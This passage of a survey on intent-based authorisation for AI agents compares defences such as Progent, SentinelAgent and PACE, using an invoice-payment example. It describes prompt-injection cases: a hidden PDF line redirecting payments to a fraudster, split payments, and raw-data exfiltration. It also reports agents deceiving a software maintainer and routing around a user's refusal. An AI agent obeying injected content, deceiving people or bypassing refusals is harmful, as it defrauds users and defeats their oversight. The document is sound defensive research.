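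*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that write software. It describes CapScope, which has a model predict what a task will need before the model sees any project files or tool output. The program that runs the agent checks this prediction and turns it into a ceiling on the agent's authority for the whole task. An agent that delegates part of the work proposes how much authority to pass on, but the total can't exceed the ceiling. The ceiling gives the agent some room to adapt, but if the model predicts too much, the agent keeps the unneeded authority for the whole task.

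### Changing the limits during the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the limits change as the agent learns more. Progent, their system, first has a language model write a policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After a tool returns a result, the model can propose a new policy. For "pay whatever is due this week", the policies might develop like this:

```text
P1  allow list_invoices   when { due == "this week" }

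P2  P1, and
    allow create_payment  when { invoice in ["4471", "4476"] }

P3  P2, but
    create_payment only   when { invoice in ["4471", "4476"]
                                 and amount <= 1200 }
```

The step from P1 to P2 gives the agent new authority, so it needs approval. The step from P2 to P3 only takes authority away, so it takes effect at once. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, tells the two apart. It looks for a call that the new policy P′ would allow and the old policy P would refuse. If no such call exists, the change is a narrowing:

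```text
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)        where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows
```

Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval, even if hostile text has misled the model that writes the policies. As another precaution, the model sees the tool's result only if it has already decided that a policy update might be needed.

The guarantee doesn't prevent a harmful narrowing. Suppose P2 lets the agent pay invoice 4471 to any account, and the agent then opens Holm's PDF, where the hidden line gives the fraudster's account. A misled model could tighten the rule to permit payments to that account only. The solver would correctly report a narrowing, and the new rule would take effect without anyone seeing it. Progent's guarantee would still hold, because P2 already allowed that payment, but the agent could now pay only the fraudster's account. To prevent this, P2 would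 have to name the account from the supplier list from the start.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the public collection from 2024 that AgentCap's designers also used. In each attack, a tool returns data containing an instruction for a task the user didn't set. With GPT-4o, also from 2024, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without protection and in 1.0% with Progent. The share of user tasks completed stayed about the same. On another public collection, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

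These results don't test the guarantee. In the main experiment, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver could detect an expansion, but nobody acted on the warning. The low rate therefore depends on how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the policies, along with the strict check of each call. The researchers also tried other settings on AgentDojo:

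| Setting | What happens to the policy | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | There is none | 39.9% |
| No updates | The first policy stays in force | 2.5% |
| Automatic approval | Every change takes effect | 1.0% |
| Review by a person | Someone checks the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The results of refusing every expansion fell between those of automatic approval and human review. Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it had read anything hostile. This supports Conseca's approach, at least for AgentDojo, where the user's request often makes clear what the agent will have to do.

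Only 6% of the updates needed approval, so a reviewer would have had little to do. That figure doesn't show how many tasks needed an approval, though. An employer whose staff often make requests like "pay whatever is due" would need more approvals, because each of those tasks requires adding permission to pay somebody.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile tool results may cause an update to relax the limits. The solver addresses this if somebody reviews the updates that relax the limits, but the criticism still applies if those updates are approved automatically.

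Progent also helped models that were already harder to mislead. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. When different models wrote the policies for a GPT-4o agent, the rate stayed below 5%.

### Choosing permissions for a task or a plan

A less demanding approach is to choose from permissions that already exist. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) have the authorisation server compare the meaning of the agent's task with the scopes the agent has requested, then issue a token with only those the task needs. If the payment agent asked for scopes to read invoices, create payments and change supplier details, the server would drop the last one.

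This fits into existing OAuth systems more easily than writing a new policy for every request. But even a perfect match can't be more precise than the scopes. The token would still contain "payments.create", so the company would need to add a structured record of the payee and amount.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that uses a model to choose the tools a task needs and removes the others. That defence let more attacks through than Progent and also blocked more legitimate work. Many attacks misuse a tool that the task needs, and a defence that can only keep or remove whole tools cannot stop them without also blocking the task.

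The match also depends on a model's judgement. Zhou and Zhang point to CAPMAS, a system that combines matching by meaning with macaroons. The macaroons stop later agents from widening the scopes, but they can't correct scopes that the model chose badly at the start.

MiniScope works from the agent's plan instead of the user's sentence. It looks for the least costly set of permissions that covers the planned calls. A basic version of the problem is:

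```text
minimise     the total cost of the chosen permissions
such that    every planned call is covered by at least one of them
```

Software for integer programming, a method for problems made up of yes-or-no choices, can solve this exactly. The answer depends on the weight somebody assigns to each permission. Suppose one permission covers all of Holm's invoices and another covers this week's invoices from every supplier. Both include invoice 4471, and neither contains the other, so there is no single "least" permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses the fact that some OAuth scopes contain others, but doesn't discuss whether its best answer is unique.

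Calculating permissions from the plan also means accepting whatever the plan contains. If the planning agent decides it needs to export the ledger to pay one invoice, the software will find the narrowest permission that allows the export. Such a plan is plausible. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more authority than necessary in over 30% of cases. MiniScope would have to reject such plans, or compare several, before its result could be called the smallest set of permissions for the task.

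Training may reduce the problem. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), researchers trained a model to choose narrower permissions when it delegates work. In one case, an agent had to determine whether satellite images, survey data and legal documents justified changing a boundary. The trained model gave each of its three helpers only the tools and files for that helper's part of the work, and the agent still completed the task. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the effect of training, so it doesn't show how often the model withholds something a helper needs.

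### Comparing intent along the chain

A limit can be right at the start and lose its meaning as agents rewrite the task for one another. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, tries to detect this. At every hand-over, a central service compares the new agent's task with the user's original request before it signs a token. The token contains the intent as text and as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The check that Patil defines works on the text and has three parts:

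1. A filter looks for suspicious words in the new task.
2. A small language model judges whether the new task contradicts the original request.
3. If the model finds a contradiction but the task contains words typical of ordinary work and none of the suspicious ones, the service ignores the model's warning.

The last part reduces false alarms, but an attacker can also use ordinary words. In Mara's case, a misled planning agent might tell the payment agent to "settle invoice 4471 using the supplier's updated bank details". The instruction doesn't contradict her request or sound suspicious.

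Patil's measurements show how hard the comparison is. The original language model detected only 1.7% of malicious tasks, but it detected 88.3% after training on 190 examples of government work. The intent check caught only 3 of 23 tasks that attackers had carefully rephrased.

Patil gives a formula for how often a malicious task would pass the filter and the model:

```text
chance of a miss  ≤  (1 − precision of the model) × (1 − precision of the filter)
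```

This bound is unsound because it uses precision, the share of alarms that are justified, when the chance of a miss depends on the share of attacks that set off an alarm. A model that raised one correct alarm a year and no others would have perfect precision and miss nearly every attack. Multiplying the two numbers is also valid only if the filter and the model fail independently, and a good paraphrase can get past both.

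The complete system did much better than its intent check alone. It also checks that delegated permissions only shrink, and it gives each agent a fixed list of permitted calls and output types. On Patil's own collection of 516 scenarios, it caught all 150 attacks and raised no false alarms. The fixed lists don't depend on interpreting language, so rephrasing the task has no effect on them. They would prevent the payment agent from exporting the ledger, but a list that includes create_payment wouldn't protect the money unless it also restricted the account.

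Patil argues, by analogy with a theorem about computer programs, that no fixed procedure can judge the intent of free text without mistakes, but acknowledges that this isn't a formal proof. The 3 out of 23 result is a more practical reason not to let such a check authorise a payment by itself.

### Guarantees and success rates

Each design makes some promise that holds even if its language model makes a mistake:

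| Method | What the software reads | What it writes | When it fixes the limits | What holds if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent certificate | The user's message and trusted details | Classes of action, resources and limits | Before the agent acts, for a short time | The agent can't exceed standing policy |
| Task-to-scope matching | The task and the requested scopes | A token with fewer scopes | When the server issues the token | The token permits nothing outside its scopes |
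| Conseca | The request and trusted context | Rules for calls and arguments | Before the agent acts | No call outside the rules goes through |
| Progent | The request, then tool results | Rules for calls and arguments | At the start, with updates | The allowed calls can't grow without approval |
| MiniScope | The agent's plan | A set of permissions | Once there is a plan | The agent never holds the reusable credentials |
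| SentinelAgent | The original request and each delegated task | A signed token for each hand-over | At every hand-over | Delegated permissions can't grow |

These promises hold only if every call goes through the gateway and the gateway's own code is correct. Even then, they don't ensure that the limits match the user's request. A policy that allowed the payment agent to pay EUR 1,900 to any account could satisfy every promise in the table and still not match what Mara asked for.

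Zhu and Wang prove a stronger result that holds only under two further conditions. The certificate must permit nothing beyond the request, and the tool's real effect must stay within the gateway's estimate. Suppose create_payment also saves the account number as the supplier's new default. If its description doesn't mention this, the gateway will approve one payment without detecting that it redirects all later ones. The company can test its tools for hidden effects, but the certificate's accuracy has to be measured, and the 40 unsafe drafts show that it was often inaccurate.

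Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. AgentCap reports that 45.6% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-4o without protection, while Shi and colleagues report 39.9% for the same model in their evaluation of Progent. Because these baselines differ by almost six points, the gap between the rates with each defence in place, 5.1% for AgentCap and 1.0% for Progent, could partly reflect differences in test setup.

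The designers of these systems ran the tests themselves. Progent has the strongest evidence because its main results come from collections of tests that other researchers wrote. Conseca, SentinelAgent and the intent certificate rely mainly on cases their own designers wrote. Zhou and Zhang's survey compares many of these defences and examines their assumptions, but does not rerun the experiments. An independent test would need attackers who know which defence they face and change their methods to get round it.

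Zhou and Zhang also want researchers to examine the unauthorised actions an agent could still take, not just those it takes. Otherwise, a weak policy could go unnoticed because the model behaves cautiously. If the certificate leaves out Holm's account number, a test should record that gap even when the payment agent happens to send the EUR 1,200 to the right account.

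## Which parts of an intention resist being written down?

Some of the errors in these tests came from weak models, and better models will make fewer. Other gaps would remain even if software interpreted every request perfectly, because the request leaves out a limit. Mara may not know the limit yet, or may think it too obvious to mention.

### Steps that become known during the work

When Mara asks the assistant to pay a scanned invoice, the payment agent has to read the scan. It could use software on the company's own machines or upload the PDF to an outside text-recognition service. Holm gets paid either way, but uploading the PDF gives another firm Holm's bank details. Mara didn't choose between the two and probably doesn't know there was a choice. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar assistant that can process records locally or through a hosted service, and conclude that permission for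 one route to a goal need not cover another.

The usual remedy, as in Zhu and Wang's two records and Progent's policy updates, is to let the agent look things up first and ask for permission to make changes once it has found out what the task needs. But the upload happens during the lookup, so a company can't assume that reading is harmless and would have to treat sending data to an outside service as a separate action. South sees a general conflict between authorising a flexible agent in advance and least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs.

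The facts can also change before the agent acts. Suppose that on Monday Mara approves the payment to go out on Friday, and on Wednesday Holm sends a credit note for EUR 300. The engine can decide again on Friday, but it can only apply the conditions somebody wrote down. Nobody wrote "unless Holm sends a credit note", because people don't list every event that would change their minds.

### Limits that nobody states

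Prohibitions are even more likely to go unsaid. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, including an attempt to trick a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

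Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a fitting term for an agent that carries out a request in a way the requester would have forbidden.

One remedy is to list what the agent may do and refuse everything else, so that nobody has to foresee every harmful action. This suits create_payment, which does one thing, much better than it suits a web browser or a command line, where a single permission covers countless actions. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, points out that AISI's agents didn't need to escape their sandbox, the closed test environment, because they already had more access than anyone meant them to use.

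A rule of "nothing beyond the request" is also stricter than many people want. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Of the 34 participants who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The user had requested neither action, and nothing in the request showed that only the call would be welcome.

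Yan also asked 35 of the participants to write their limits down beforehand by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they left most of their limits unwritten until the assistant was about to act.

### The right invoice with the wrong account

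A hidden instruction can also fit the declared intent. Suppose Holm's PDF has the right supplier, invoice number and amount but a false bank account, and the declared intent doesn't specify an account. Every field the engine can compare is then correct, and the request chain is genuine.

To find the fault, the engine needs a record of where the call's contents came from. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two graphs, or networks of linked items, that meet at each tool call:

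```text
Delegation graph: who passed authority to whom
  Mara  →  planning agent  →  payment agent  →  create_payment

Provenance graph: where the content came from
  Mara's message  →  invoice number   →  create_payment
  Holm's PDF      →  amount, account  →  create_payment
```

The delegation graph determines how much authority is available for the call, and the provenance graph determines whether the content that led to the call may use it. Holm's PDF appears only in the provenance graph, so checking every signature in the request chain would reveal nothing about it. Some things, such as a mailbox, appear in both graphs, because an agent needs permission to read the mailbox and the messages in it may contain hostile text.

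AgentCap uses a simple form of provenance when it checks whether a recipient's account comes from a trusted source. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, build a fuller graph and check it immediately before each call. For the Holm payment, their system would go through these steps:

1. It freezes the proposed call, so that nothing can change between the check and the payment.
2. It looks up each argument among the values it has recorded so far. The invoice number matches Mara's message, and the account matches the PDF.
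3. It searches the graph for a path from untrusted content, or from a secret, to an effect that the company has marked as unsafe. If there is one, it finds the cheapest way to cut the path, which usually means blocking the call.
4. It lists the call's effects and compares them with a permission built only from Mara's authenticated request. The nine conditions include the budget, whether the request is still current, and attenuation.
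5. It allows, changes or refuses the call, and records the origin of any result.

The origin stays with the data. If the agent copies the account from the PDF into the supplier list and then reads it back, the new entry keeps the PDF's untrusted label. But the graph covers only one run of the agent, so a false account that somebody put into the list last week would have whatever label the company gives the whole list.

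Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight public collections with three models. Across 79 combinations of attack type and model, it let through the fewest attacks in 62 and tied for the fewest in 14. On AgentDojo, the most successful type of attack in each setting gave these results:

| Model | Successful attacks, without → with PACE | Task score, without → with PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% → 0.0% | 62.6 → 59.7 |
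| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% → 5.1% | 75.7 → 75.3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100.0% → 8.1% | 73.8 → 72.1 |

PACE did worst on a strengthened set of InjecAgent attacks, 30.8% of which still succeeded against the GPT model. The researchers also ran a small test in which software kept rewording attacks to try to get past the defence. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it, although with so few cases the true success rate with PACE could be as high as 11%.

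A separate test on 1,167 cases compared the parts of the system. On the AgentDojo cases, either main check alone stopped every attack. But the path check in step 3, used alone, cut the share of completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%, presumably because almost any useful call contains something the agent has read. With the request check in step 4, the share of completed tasks was 64.6%.

The version that Li and colleagues tested therefore lets the request check overrule the path check. This recovers most of the lost work, but their proof that no untrusted path reaches an unsafe effect doesn't cover calls allowed this way. The complete system still reduced the share of completed tasks from 66.7% to 33.3% on the cases from AgentDyn, another collection, though the drop was less than three points on the full collection.

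PACE helps most when the right account has a trusted source. Zhou and Zhang note that a trusted directory can supply evidence of who a recipient is without gaining any power to approve a payment, and the company's supplier list could do this for Holm. But if Holm is a new supplier and Mara writes "pay the attached invoice", the PDF is the only source for the account, and her request seems to cover it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's goal can fall within the authority of the request. The engine can establish that the account came from an unverified document, but not whether the account is really Holm's. Somebody has to check by phoning Holm on a number that doesn't come from the PDF.

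### What changes when agents restate the task

Suppose Mara asks the assistant to pay invoice 4471 if the goods have arrived. The planning agent finds a delivery note from Holm, overlooks that it belongs to another order, and tells the payment agent, "Delivery confirmed, pay invoice 4471." The payment agent receives a statement that the goods have arrived instead of Mara's condition. The payee, account and amount all match her request, so the payment passes a check on those fields.

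Bhushan, who designs access systems for companies, considers conveying intent harder than establishing who an agent is. In his experience, the intent behind an authorisation gets lost as work passes between agents, programs and tools. He offers no measurements, but Patil's intent check caught only 3 of 23 carefully rephrased attacks, which suggests that software can't reliably detect a change of meaning by comparing one sentence with the next.

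It is safer to pass on Mara's original record unchanged and derive each agent's limits from it rather than from the previous agent's summary. The company can also require a signed record from the warehouse system that the goods for invoice 4471 have arrived, similar to the attestations in MAPL.

This works only until the condition reaches a program that has no place for it. A bank's payment form has fields for the payee and the amount, but none for "if the goods have arrived". The last program that can check the condition therefore has to enforce it, and the company has to identify that program in advance.

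### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Suppose Mara asks the assistant to reconcile the month's supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to describe a "cumulative" failure, in which a step that is acceptable by itself completes something the user ruled out.

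Muruaga's forbidden pairs wouldn't help, because the task requires the agent to read invoices and then send a file. The difference lies in what the file contains. Hossain and colleagues therefore use a monitor outside the agent that records which sources each file came from:

```text
sources(new file)  ⊇  sources(input 1) ∪ sources(input 2) ∪ ...
```

The new file keeps at least all the sources of its inputs, so the agent can't hide the raw rows by copying them twice. But a file of totals comes from the same rows, so the monitor also has to check its record of what the agent did to them and apply a rule that allows adding them up but not copying them. If the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

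In tests with two small open-weight models, the agents caused a forbidden effect in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. When the system blocked every violation and every "unknown", this fell to 6 and 7, but each model completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks. These results depend on complete records. When parts of the record were missing, the monitor caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and the agents completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

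Amounts can add up in the same way. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of approval prompts for agents, found that an attack which split one payment into small ones always succeeded when the company had set no limit on the running total, and always failed when it had. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined effects among the main unsolved problems in the field. A company can enforce such a limit once it has set one, but somebody first has to anticipate which combination of actions needs limiting.

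### Asking the user again

When a record leaves something open, the system can show Mara the exact payment and ask whether she wants it, but evidence suggests that people don't make these judgments well.

In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the request. In a second group, a model handled some actions itself and passed the rest to participants, who approved 46.1% of the overreaching ones. Participants who had written their own rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their "ask" rules sent to them.

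That last figure isn't directly comparable, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a kind of action wasn't asked the question. But even counting the actions that "never" rules stopped, this group blocked only 39.6% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided everything. It also had fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, so fewer prompts didn't make people stricter, perhaps because having written a rule made them feel protected.

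Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. Someone who lets the assistant call the airport may simply like the idea, and has then formed an intention that they didn't have when they made the request. Hossain and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving their 80 participants scenarios with an explicit restriction. Each person judged six harmful and six legitimate requests on one of four screens:

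| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For report.csv, the last screen quoted Mara's restriction and stated directly above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. Arranging them better may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people did no better with the last screen than with the log.

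The best screen took people twice as long to use as the simplest one, and they still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. They were volunteers in a session of about 20 minutes. Half the requests they saw were harmful, which gave them much more reason to stay alert than a clerk who meets one bad request in a thousand.

Neither study lasted long enough to measure fatigue, but incident reports show signs of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, permits whatever code that script contains. The counts cover only reported failures, so they don't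 measure how often approval works.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Software that learned Mara's preferences from her clicks could therefore treat tiredness as consent. Refusals can also be unclear. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

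### What a signature proves

A company might ask Mara to sign each approval with a key on her own device. A valid signature shows that someone with that key signed exactly this record, which may state that EUR 1,200 should go to a certain account. To conclude that Mara meant this payment to happen, the tool's owner has to assume four more things:

1. Mara used the key, and not a thief or another program on her device.
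2. The screen showed her the same payment that the record contains.
3. She read it and understood it.
4. The tool will do what the record describes and nothing else.

A fingerprint or a physical key helps with the first assumption. For the second, Hossain and colleagues use the monitor's record, instead of the agent's description, to show the tool, file and recipient on the screen. They check again if the arguments change after the review. Testing the tool can support the fourth assumption.

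No signature scheme can establish the third. If the participants in Hossain and colleagues' study had signed their approvals, every signature on a harmful request would have been valid.

A signature also can't protect an action that runs without asking the user for approval. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, one attack always succeeded because the agent claimed that the user had asked it to save something to its memory, and the policy allowed such requests without approval. The company needs independent evidence of who made a request before it lets that request skip approval.

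### Should intent stay out of access rules?

A sceptic could argue that, with so many gaps, intent has no place in access rules. On this view, a tool should enforce what a company can state exactly, such as Mara's EUR 2,000 limit and the list of approved supplier accounts. Her declared intent should go into a log, where an auditor can weigh it with other evidence. An auditor can cope with a vague or mistaken record, but a policy engine has to decide at once, and Zhu and Wang's models often extracted the wrong details.

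If the company requires every payment to go to an account on its supplier list, a payment to the false account in Holm's PDF breaks that rule, whatever Mara intended. But an audit would catch this only after the money has left.

The reply is Zhu and Wang's rule that intent may narrow authority but never grant it. Let S be the set of calls that standing policy allows, and I the set that fits the declared intent. There are three possible rules:

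```text
intent only in the log:          allowed = S
intent narrows policy:           allowed = S ∩ I
intent replaces policy:          allowed = I
```

The consequences differ when somebody lacks authority or the record is wrong:

| Case | Only in the log | Narrows policy | Replaces policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon declares that he wants to pay Holm | Refused | Refused | **Paid** |
| The agent tries to pay a genuine EUR 450 invoice that Mara didn't mention | **Paid** | Refused | Refused |
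| The record wrongly includes that invoice | **Paid** | **Paid** | **Paid** |
| The record wrongly omits an invoice that Mara asked for | Paid | **Refused** | **Refused** |

Bold marks the wrong outcomes. If intent only narrows policy, a mistaken record can never allow a payment that the sceptic's rule would refuse. At worst, a record that is too broad gives the same result as having no intent check. A record that is too narrow blocks legitimate work, but that is easier to put right than a wrong payment.

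The experiments give the reply some support. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's own restriction, their monitor caught 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 cases. General warnings about sensitive actions couldn't replace what the user had ruled out. In Yan's study, the model that compared each action with the task flagged all seven overreaching actions, and the people it asked then approved almost half of them. It also flagged three of the 11 actions that the task required, so a system that refused every flagged action would have blocked necessary work. Yan used only 18 scripted actions and one verdict on each, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

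The guarantee also depends on S staying the same. If the finance department raises Mara's limit to EUR 10,000 because it expects the intent check to catch mistakes, a record that is too broad can allow more damage than before. The same happens if people get so many refusals that they start approving exceptions without reading them.

The sceptic's argument is strongest for the parts of an intention that only a person can interpret, such as the free-text goal that McGuinness's design already leaves to approvers and auditors. For the Holm payment, the engine can compare the invoice, account, amount and number of payments exactly. If Mara adds "unless something looks odd", that condition should be logged and shown to whoever approves the payment.

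## What stands in the way of using this across organisations?

So far, Mara's employer has owned the payment tool and could decide which records to trust. But the bank that holds the money may offer create_payment as its own tool. The payment agent's call then leaves the company, and the bank has to judge a request made by agents it doesn't run, on behalf of a clerk it may know only as a name on an account.

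### What the bank has to decide

The bank can check any signature if it has the matching public key, but it also needs to know whose key that is and what the holder may vouch for. For example, it might trust the company's login server to identify the company's own staff, but not another customer's. If the planning agent comes from an outside firm, the bank can either trust that firm's key as well or rely on the company to have checked the agent.

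The bank then has to match the names in the token with its own records. The company's login server identifies Mara as "mara", while the bank may identify her as user 88213. If the bank matches people by email address and the company later gives Mara's old address to someone else, that person gets her rights at the bank.

The two organisations may also mean different things by the same permission. To the company, "payments.create" means paying supplier invoices. The bank keeps no list of the company's suppliers, and its nearest permission might include standing orders and transfers abroad. If the bank translates the company's permission into its own, Mara's authority grows, even though both organisations followed their own rules. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, find that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so software can't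 reliably check whether a hand-over narrows them. A structured record of the payee, account and amount leaves less room for error, but the company and the bank first have to agree on what its fields mean.

### Getting Mara's identity to the bank

The IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026) describes a general way for a program in one organisation to get access in another. The program exchanges its token at its own organisation's server for a grant, a signed record addressed to the other organisation's server. It then exchanges the grant at that second server for an access token. Programs repeat the procedure at every further boundary between organisations.

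This leaves many details open. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, fill them in for the case where the receiving service already accepts logins from the sender's login server, as many office applications do. Their grant is called an ID-JAG for short. The Holm payment would go like this:

1. Mara logs in at the company's login server, which gives the assistant a signed statement of who she is.
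2. The assistant returns the statement to the login server and asks for a grant addressed to the bank.
3. The login server applies the company's policy and issues the grant.
4. The assistant presents the grant to the bank's authorisation server.
5. The bank checks the signature, the address and the expiry time, finds its own record of Mara, and applies its own policy.
6. If it accepts the request, the bank issues its own access token, and the payment agent uses that to call create_payment.

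The grant might contain:

```json
{ "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "mara",
  "aud": "bank-login",
  "client_id": "finance-assistant",
  "jti": "grant-0071",
  "iat": 1795608000,
  "exp": 1795608300,
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "payment_initiation",
      "creditorName": "Holm",
      "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR",
                            "amount": "1200.00" } } ] }
```

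The bank stays in control because it decides whether to honour the grant and what its own token will permit. The payment tool only has to check tokens from the bank's server. Mara doesn't have to approve anything at the bank, which is convenient but gives the company's login server a lot of power. An attacker who took over the login server could request grants in the name of any employee, at every service that trusts it.

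Parecki and colleagues recommend the method only for programs that can store a secret securely, such as software on a company's server. An app on Mara's phone should instead send her to the bank to approve the access herself.

ID-JAG works only if the bank already accepts the company's logins, so it doesn't help if the bank insists that customers log in with its own card reader. It also leaves out most of the request chain, because the grant identifies Mara and the assistant but the draft has no rules for the agents in between. A program may send a token that identifies an agent, but the login server has to decide how to handle it. Parecki and colleagues warn that a program could combine Mara's genuine login with an unrelated agent's token and get a grant that overstates what the agent may do. Until those rules exist, the bank can use an ID-JAG to block Jon but not a particular planning agent.

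### When the request crosses a second boundary

Suppose the assistant sends the invoice to an outside invoicing service, which then calls the bank. The service and the bank both accept logins from Mara's company. The assistant gets a grant for the invoicing service in the usual way, but that grant can't be used at the bank because each grant is valid for only one recipient. The invoicing service needs a separate grant for the bank, but it has no login statement to present, and Mara may have gone home by then.

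The agent can't write a grant itself either. In *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, McGuinness (2026) assumes that each service knows Mara by a different identifier and that only the login server can match them. An agent can give up some of its authority (attenuation), but it can't work out an identifier it never received. So attenuation, which works well inside one organisation, isn't enough across organisations.

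In McGuinness's proposal, the invoicing service asks for a short statement that Mara's request is still in progress. The statement comes from a party that the login server trusts to issue it, such as the invoicing service's own authorisation server. Only the program with the matching key can use the statement, and only once, before it expires in at most five minutes. It contains an identifier for the chain and a list of the programs involved so far, but not Mara's name.

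The login server uses the identifier to look up what it recorded at the start: who the user is, how she logged in, which services and scopes the request may involve, how many hops it may take and when it expires. If the bank is among those services, the login server issues a new ID-JAG containing the bank's own identifier for Mara.

This gives the company one place to cancel the request, because the login server can refuse the next grant, but it can't recall access tokens the bank has already issued.

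But the login server must know the possible destinations at the start. If the invoicing service later finds that Holm wants to be paid in Swedish kronor, and the company never listed a currency exchange, the login server has to refuse the request. The company could list every service an agent might need, but that would make the limit much looser. The proposal also covers only services that accept the same login server. If the currency exchange trusts the bank but has never dealt with Mara's company, it would have to rely on the bank to identify her.

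### What the record gives away

For an ordinary transfer, the bank needs the payer, the payee, the account and the amount. A full request chain also shows which clerk asked, which AI products the company uses and which outside firms run them. If the declared intent gives Mara's goal as "pay Holm's deposit for the new warehouse in Lyon", the record also reveals the warehouse to every service that receives it. The company should therefore send the bank only the payment details and keep the goal, such as the one in a Mission Intent, to itself.

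Identifiers create a separate problem, because services that know Mara by the same one can compare records and follow her work. Giving each service a different identifier for her makes this harder, but Prasad and colleagues put a fixed identifier for the whole job into every token, so services could still tell that two tokens belong together. McGuinness keeps the chain identifier out of the tokens that tools receive and shows it only to the parties that continue the chain. If those parties might collude, the login server can give each of them a different reference. Agent names and other request details may still reveal the connection, and the login server itself can see every service that Mara's agents use.

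Even setting this up can leak information. Parecki and colleagues forbid a service from publishing the list of login servers whose grants it accepts, because a bank's list could reveal its business customers.

Prasad and colleagues let a company choose how much of the chain each token discloses. Every omission rules out some checks at the bank:

| What the bank wants to check | Full chain | Part of the chain | Current agent only |
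|---|---|---|---|
| Has it approved the agent now calling? | Possible | Only if the token names that agent | Possible |
| Did agent X take part earlier? | Possible | Only if the token names X | Impossible |
| Did the request avoid agent X? | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Did agent X act before agent Y? | Possible | Only if the token names both | Impossible |
| Did X hand the request directly to Y? | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
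| Were there at most three agents? | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |

This choice doesn't affect Mara's own limit, because the token identifies the user separately. The bank can apply the limit in all three cases if it can match the identifier to its own records.

Partial disclosure is the easiest kind to misread. A token that lists the planning agent and the payment agent looks complete, but the company may have left out an outside agent between them. Prasad and colleagues therefore forbid recipients to draw conclusions from a name's absence, even when the list is complete.

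The company could instead check the chain itself and send the bank only the result, such as "no outside agent took part". This protects the company's privacy, but the bank has to trust that the company checked properly. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, might reduce the need for that trust. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the pattern of checks would still be visible, showing when an agent acted and which service it used. Investigators need to link those events, but privacy requires keeping them unlinked, and the survey found no framework that meets both needs.

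### How much current software could supply

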